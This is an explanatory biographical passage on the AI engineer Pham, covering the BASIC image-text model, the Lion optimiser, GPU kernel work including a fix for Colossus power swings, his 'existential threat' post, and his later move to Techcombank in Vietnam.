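Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, trained a model called BASIC on pictures paired with text. They followed two earlier models, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN, and Pham had also worked on ALIGN. An image encoder $F$ turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder $G$ does the same for each caption. Training pulls the two lists of a matching pair together and pushes the others apart. For picture $x_i$ in a batch of $B$ pairs, the loss is

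$$-\log\frac{\exp(F(x_i)^{\top}G(y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp(F(x_i)^{\top}G(y_k)/\tau)}$$

where $y_i$ is the picture's own caption and $\tau$ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between captions. A mirror-image loss compares each caption with all the pictures. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest.

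| | CLIP | ALIGN | BASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image–text pairs | 0.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 6.6 billion |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| ImageNet accuracy, no ImageNet labels | 76.2% | 76.4% | 85.7% |

The largest BASIC model has 3 billion weights, almost four times as many as its predecessors.

Large batches take a lot of memory because training must store the intermediate results of every layer for every example until it has computed the gradients. The usual remedy of splitting the batch into small pieces, processing each separately and averaging their gradients doesn't work here, because the loss for one picture depends on all 65,536 captions in the batch.

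Pham and colleagues get round this by running the encoders twice. The first time, they process the batch in pieces and keep only the final list of numbers for each picture and caption, which takes little memory. They use these lists to compute the full loss and how each list should change. Then they run each piece again, recompute its intermediate results, and use the stored changes to work out the gradients for the weights. For the largest model, they split each batch into eight pieces of 8,192 pairs. Peak memory now depends on the size of a piece, but the method requires one extra pass through the encoders. To save a further 11 gigabytes, the team added the gradients directly to the optimiser's running averages, which makes one of the averages approximate.

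Their second solution avoids the approximation. It splits the weights across four cores, gathers them only when a layer needs them, and recomputes the layers that take little computation instead of storing their outputs. For a medium-sized model with a batch of about a million pairs, a training step took 8.4 seconds, compared with 9.8 for the first method, but used more memory (15.4 gigabytes per core, compared with 12.6). The second method also needs more manual design.

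Larger batches took all this effort, but they seem to have helped less than the extra data or the larger model. With the number of training examples held constant, raising the batch size from 4,096 to 32,768 lifted the medium model from 64.8% to 70.1%, with successive doublings adding 2.9, 1.7 and 0.7 points. Adding the JFT pictures brought 5.8 points, and moving from the small to the medium model brought 11.7. The paper also proves an upper limit on the gap between training and test performance that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the batch size. This gives a reason to expect larger batches to help, but it doesn't show how much they help in practice.

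"Zero-shot" in the title means that BASIC trained on no labelled ImageNet examples. It did learn from other labels, because about 5 billion of its pairs are JFT pictures whose class labels the team had turned into captions, and its image encoder first trained on those same labels. Meta Pseudo Labels, by contrast, had used JFT without labels. BASIC also did poorly on kinds of images that its training data lacked, and classified only 40.3% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 88.3% for CLIP.

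BASIC did especially well on unfamiliar kinds of images. It scored 95.7% on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, 23 points above Meta Pseudo Labels. When the team trained BASIC further on ImageNet's labels, its ImageNet accuracy rose but its scores on most of the harder test sets fell. In the worst case, it gained 3 points on ImageNet and lost 8.3 on ImageNet-R. The team cautions that this is a correlation, but it fits the suspicion that Meta Pseudo Labels owed part of its record to learning patterns specific to ImageNet.

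### The Lion optimiser

BASIC improved again when Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) changed the rule that updates its weights. They found the new rule, Lion, by automated search and described it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Pham was seventh of the twelve authors, and Chen and Liang are listed as the core contributors. The paper came out in February 2023, a month before Pham joined Augment.

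The method resembled architecture search, except that the candidates were short programs. The search started from AdamW, the standard optimiser, and randomly inserted, deleted or altered lines. It tested each new program by training a small model for up to 20 minutes. The search took about 3,000 TPU-days. The team then tried the best programs on larger tasks and simplified the winner by hand.

For each weight $w$, Lion keeps one running average $m$ of past gradients. With the new gradient $g$, it computes

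$$c=0.9\,m+0.1\,g,\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(\mathrm{sign}(c)+\lambda w),\qquad m\leftarrow 0.99\,m+0.01\,g$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda w$ gently pulls weights towards zero. If $m$ is 0.2 and $g$ is −1, then $c$ is 0.08, and the weight goes down by $\eta$ (leaving the pull aside). If $g$ is −3, $c$ is −0.12 and the weight goes up by $\eta$. Only the sign counts, so every weight moves by the same amount. The two different averages let Lion remember a long history while still reacting to the latest gradient, and versions with a single average did worse. AdamW stores two averages per weight, so Lion also saves memory.

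Replacing BASIC's earlier optimiser with Lion raised its accuracy without ImageNet labels from 85.7% to 88.3%, almost level with Noisy Student. Its accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet rose from 90.9% to 91.1%, the 2023 record.

On language models with up to 7.5 billion weights, however, Chen and colleagues found no difference in perplexity, and they expect no benefit with batches smaller than 64. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) says the abrupt sign function can keep some models from settling on a solution, and describes a variant that replaces it with a smooth curve. Another automated search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at sign-based updates but kept parts of Adam. Candidates were tested on runs of only 500 steps, so the result is modest evidence for sign-based updates. Google adopted Lion for the model that predicts clicks on its search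 advertisements.

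## Engineering at Augment, xAI and OpenAI, public statements on AI, and the return to Vietnam

Pham joined Augment in March 2023, when it had fewer than ten employees, and his work turned from published research to engineering. On his home page, written after the company had raised $252 million at a valuation of $977 million, he says he is interested in fast GPU kernels for neural networks, "which mostly mean transformers". A GPU kernel is a small program that runs directly on a graphics processor. He doesn't list the kernels he wrote for Augment, but fast ones would help the company because a tool that suggests code while a programmer types has to respond quickly, and slow kernels also raise the computing bill.

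### What a faster kernel does

A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory, but it has a small amount of fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Much of the skill in writing kernels is in fetching each number once and using it as often as possible.

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in a neural network. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, a simple kernel computes each of the 16 results separately. Each result uses a row of four numbers from the first matrix and a column of four from the second, so the kernel fetches 16 × 8 = 128 numbers from memory. A better kernel computes the results in four 2×2 blocks. Each block uses two rows and two columns, or 16 numbers, so the kernel does the same arithmetic but fetches only 4 × 16 = 64 numbers, half as many.

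In general, blocks of size $b \times b$ cut the traffic by a factor of $b$, so blocks 128 wide, a common size, cut it 128-fold. The fast memory limits the block size because it has to hold the pieces in use. CUTLASS, an Nvidia library that Pham recommends on his page, supplies code for this kind of block-by-block calculation, which programmers can adapt to their own networks.

ENAS had saved computation by not training thousands of networks separately. A faster kernel speeds up every network that uses it without changing the network's design.

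### The Colossus power problem

Pham's first task at xAI required a kernel that deliberately used more electricity. According to Bao Lam, Pham had signed his contract and was due to start the following week when xAI called him in early to collect and set up a laptop. A senior colleague then contacted him about a critical problem with Colossus, the company's supercomputer, and asked if he could solve it that morning. Its GPUs' power use was rising and falling in unison, which could have damaged the turbines that supplied the electricity.

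Swings like this come from how large models train. Each GPU works on its own share of the data, then the GPUs exchange results before starting the next step. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less while waiting for the exchange. One GPU's swing is harmless, but Colossus had 100,000 GPUs working in step. In the livestream that introduced Grok 3, Musk compared them to an orchestra whose musicians all play or fall silent together.

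Pham gave no power figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each GPU draws 700 watts while it calculates and 300 while it waits, and that each five-second cycle has four seconds of calculation and one of waiting. Pham's kernel gave the GPUs extra work during the low-power phase. Suppose this raises their power use while waiting to 600 watts. For 100,000 GPUs, the totals in megawatts (MW) are:

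| | Without the kernel | With the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| While calculating | 70 MW | 70 MW |
| While waiting | 30 MW | 60 MW |
| Swing | 40 MW | 10 MW |
| Average | 62 MW | 68 MW |

The swing shrinks by three-quarters, but the average rises by 6 MW, or about 10%, which adds 144 megawatt-hours of electricity a day.

Bao Lam describes the problem as resonance, which would make the timing of the load swings as important as their size. Turbines and generators have rates at which they naturally oscillate, and if the load rises and falls at one of those rates, each push adds to the one before. In a simple model, the movement at resonance is $1/(2\zeta)$ times what a steady push of the same strength would cause, where $\zeta$ measures how quickly the oscillation dies away. With $\zeta = 0.01$, the movement is 50 times as large. It is also proportional to the strength of the push, so a kernel that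 cuts the load swings by three-quarters cuts the movement by three-quarters too, but some resonance remains because the load still varies at the same rate.

Musk heard about the higher power consumption the next day and concluded that the oscillations were unavoidable. He had xAI put Tesla Megapacks, which are large industrial batteries, between the turbines and the computers. The turbines charged the batteries, and the batteries powered the chips. (Bao Lam writes "CPUs", but almost certainly means the GPUs.)

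In the example, batteries would let the turbines supply a steady 62 MW. The batteries would add 8 MW during the four seconds of calculation and absorb 32 MW during the second of waiting. Both amount to 32 megajoules, or about 9 kilowatt-hours, much less than an electric car's battery holds. The batteries would therefore need to deliver and absorb a lot of power quickly, but not store much energy. If only the difference went through them and a tenth of that energy were lost, they would waste an average of about 0.6 MW, compared with 6 MW for the kernel. If all the power went through them, as Bao Lam's description suggests, they would waste about 6 MW too, and their advantage over the kernel would be a steadier load rather than less wasted energy. The kernel's main advantage was that one programmer could write it quickly.

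This is Pham's own account, and Tuoi Tre News also relies on his social media posts for its shorter version. Musk's livestream supports the claim that Colossus had the problem, but Bao Lam doesn't report that Musk mentioned Pham or his kernel. Pham was working for Musk when he told the story, partly in praise of him. He called the battery idea genius and said Musk's breadth of vision and unconventional thinking were worth learning from, while acknowledging Musk's controversial reputation. It is easy to believe that Pham wrote such a kernel, but harder to judge how much it mattered, and Bao Lam doesn't report whether xAI kept using it after the batteries arrived.

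### Grok 3 and OpenAI

Pham also worked on Grok 3 itself. Minh Vy writes that Pham helped optimise its attention kernel, while Lecourrier.vn refers to its attention mechanism. A new mechanism would change what the model computes, whereas a better kernel produces the same results faster. Minh Vy's version is probably right, given Pham's work at Augment.

Attention is a good target for this kind of work because it produces so many intermediate numbers. A transformer can compute a score between each word and every other word, so an input of 10,000 words can have 100 million scores, and the model repeats the calculation many times in each layer. A simple kernel writes all the scores to main memory, reads them back to turn them into attention weights, and then reads the weights back to compute the averages.

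Kernels usually solve this by processing the words in blocks and keeping only running totals. In the earlier example of "the black cat", the exponentials of the three scores were 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09, and the hidden states were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the first block is "the" and "black", the kernel adds their exponentials to get 10.11, then multiplies each state by its exponential and adds the results to get (2.72, 7.39). For "cat", it adds 20.09 to every total, giving 30.20 and (22.81, 27.48). Dividing the second total by the first gives (0.76, 0.91), the same context vector as before, without storing the full list of attention weights. Real kernels also subtract the largest score found so far to keep the exponentials from growing too large.

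Neither Minh Vy nor Lecourrier.vn describes what Pham changed in Grok 3's kernel or how much time it saved.

He stayed at xAI for about a year at most. NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Due To "Scary" And "Dangerous" Mental Health Toll* reports, based on his LinkedIn profile, that he spent just over seven months at OpenAI as a member of technical staff, so he must have arrived around July 2025. According to Lecourrier.vn's profile, which doesn't explain his role, he worked there with a team developing AI chips. Someone who writes kernels could help such a team decide how much fast memory to include, for example, and could write the good kernels a new chip needs before anyone can train a model on it efficiently.

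At OpenAI, Pham also kept what Lecourrier.vn calls an "open journal", a daily record of his tasks and discussions about his projects, which colleagues could read and comment on. None of these accounts cites a document from xAI or OpenAI, so the details of both jobs come from Pham's own statements and press reports.

### The "existential threat" post

Speaking about his decision at 24 to take a doctorate, Pham said he wanted AI to be closer to humans, according to Lecourrier.vn. In February 2026, he wrote on X, "Today, I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." He asked what would be left for humans to do when AI became "overly good" and disrupted everything, and added that this was a matter of "when, not if".

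On 12 February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted the first sentence, so he had written the post at least two weeks before he left OpenAI. The article also reported on a researcher leaving Anthropic and another leaving OpenAI over ethical concerns.

In debates about AI, an "existential" threat usually means that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. Anyone who read only the sentence in Axios could easily have thought Pham meant this. The longer quotation in NDTV points to a different fear, that people will become redundant. Pham asks what humans will do, which assumes that they are still around. "Overly good" describes an AI's ability, not whether it obeys, and an AI that followed every instruction could still leave people with nothing useful to do.

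Pham's question seems to be as much about purpose as about jobs, and he didn't mention wages or unemployment. He also didn't argue that "disrupts everything" covers more than work, or that people the economy no longer needs would eventually lose political power too, though one could argue either.

Pham wrote "when, not if" because he was certain that AI would become good enough to disrupt everything, but he gave no date. He also didn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, so the post can't be read as a forecast that AGI was close.

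He also did not explain what had changed "today". Axios connected that month's warnings to new models that could build complex products and then improve their own work, and reported that OpenAI's latest model had helped to train itself. An OpenAI engineer would have known about this, but any link to his post is a guess. Axios also noted that most people at the AI companies still expected to steer the technology without serious damage to society.

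None of Pham's best-known papers is about AI safety, and press reports describe his jobs at xAI and OpenAI as engineering roles. The post shows that someone who helped build these systems had come to find them threatening. It is weak evidence that people will become redundant, because he gave no reasons for his prediction.

### Leaving OpenAI

Pham announced on X on 26 February 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, according to Chau Anh. He called his time there and at xAI a "once-in-a-lifetime experience" and praised his colleagues. He wrote that he was proud to have helped create "extremely intelligent entities that will meaningfully improve our lives". He also said the intensity of the work had left him burnt out and harmed his mental health, so he would take a break from frontier AI labs, go back to Vietnam with his family and try something new.

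NDTV reported the departure alongside the earlier post and the resignations of Zoe Hitzig from OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic, who had both voiced wider concerns. In the passages the press quotes, Pham gave burnout as his reason and didn't criticise OpenAI or mention the threat he had described two weeks before. His optimism about the systems he had helped build doesn't contradict that post, since AI could improve people's lives and still leave them with less to do.

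### Techcombank

Less than three months later, Pham had joined Techcombank as director of its artificial intelligence transformation division (*Giám đốc Khối Chuyển đổi Trí tuệ Nhân tạo*). The bank's half-year report records the appointment, which makes it the best-documented step in his career since Google. He is the youngest member of the bank's management, according to Minh Vy.

Minh Vy reports that the bank's chief executive, Jens Lottner, expects virtual agents to take over its everyday operations from people. Lottner says employees will instead design business models, supervise and control the machines, and look for new ways to serve customers. That is one answer to the question Pham asked in February, but in the remarks Minh Vy reports, Lottner doesn't say how many people the bank would need for this work. Minh Vy doesn't list Pham's duties, but if the division is to carry out Lottner's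 plan, Pham will be helping to bring about the kind of change he worried about.

Lecourrier.vn describes the move as a way for him to use his international experience to develop practical solutions. The profile traces his interest in practical work to his time at the software company VMware, which strengthened his belief that computing should meet real needs as well as solve difficult problems.

Pham is also a judge and mentor in the second season of *AI Thực Chiến* ("AI in action"), a national contest run as a television game show. Techcombank is its only sponsor and organises it with the state broadcaster VTV, the National Data Centre and the National Data Association, with the Ministry of Public Security as patron. Contestants build AI tools for areas such as health care, education and tourism. In October, the government's online newspaper, Báo Chính phủ, reported that the contest had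 drawn nearly 1,000 applications and that the best 100 teams had completed the national round online (*AI Thực chiến mùa 2*, 2026). The contestants' average age was 22.8. According to the organisers, about 80% of the 100 teams had won international prizes, published research or put a product into use. Techcombank will give the winning team a scholarship worth $1 million.

### The visiting professorship and AI in Vietnam

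Pham was planning to work with Vietnamese researchers well before he left OpenAI. On a visit to Ho Chi Minh City in December 2024, while he was still at xAI, he met Vũ Hải Quân, then the head of Vietnam National University Ho Chi Minh City. Lecourrier.vn reports that the meeting opened the way to a partnership. In May 2025 the university invited him to join its visiting professor programme, with a focus on AI architecture and hardware, according to Tuoi Tre News.

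The role involves teaching and research at two of the university's members, the University of Science and the University of Information Technology. It is unclear how much of this he has done. Chau Anh wrote in March 2026 that Pham had taught there and helped advance AI research, but in September Lecourrier.vn still described the work as upcoming.

Pham thinks researchers can help science in Vietnam without giving up international work. He prefers to build links that let expertise move in both directions, and the visiting post allows him to do this while learning what difficulties Vietnamese teams face. He considers money only part of the main challenge for AI in the country.
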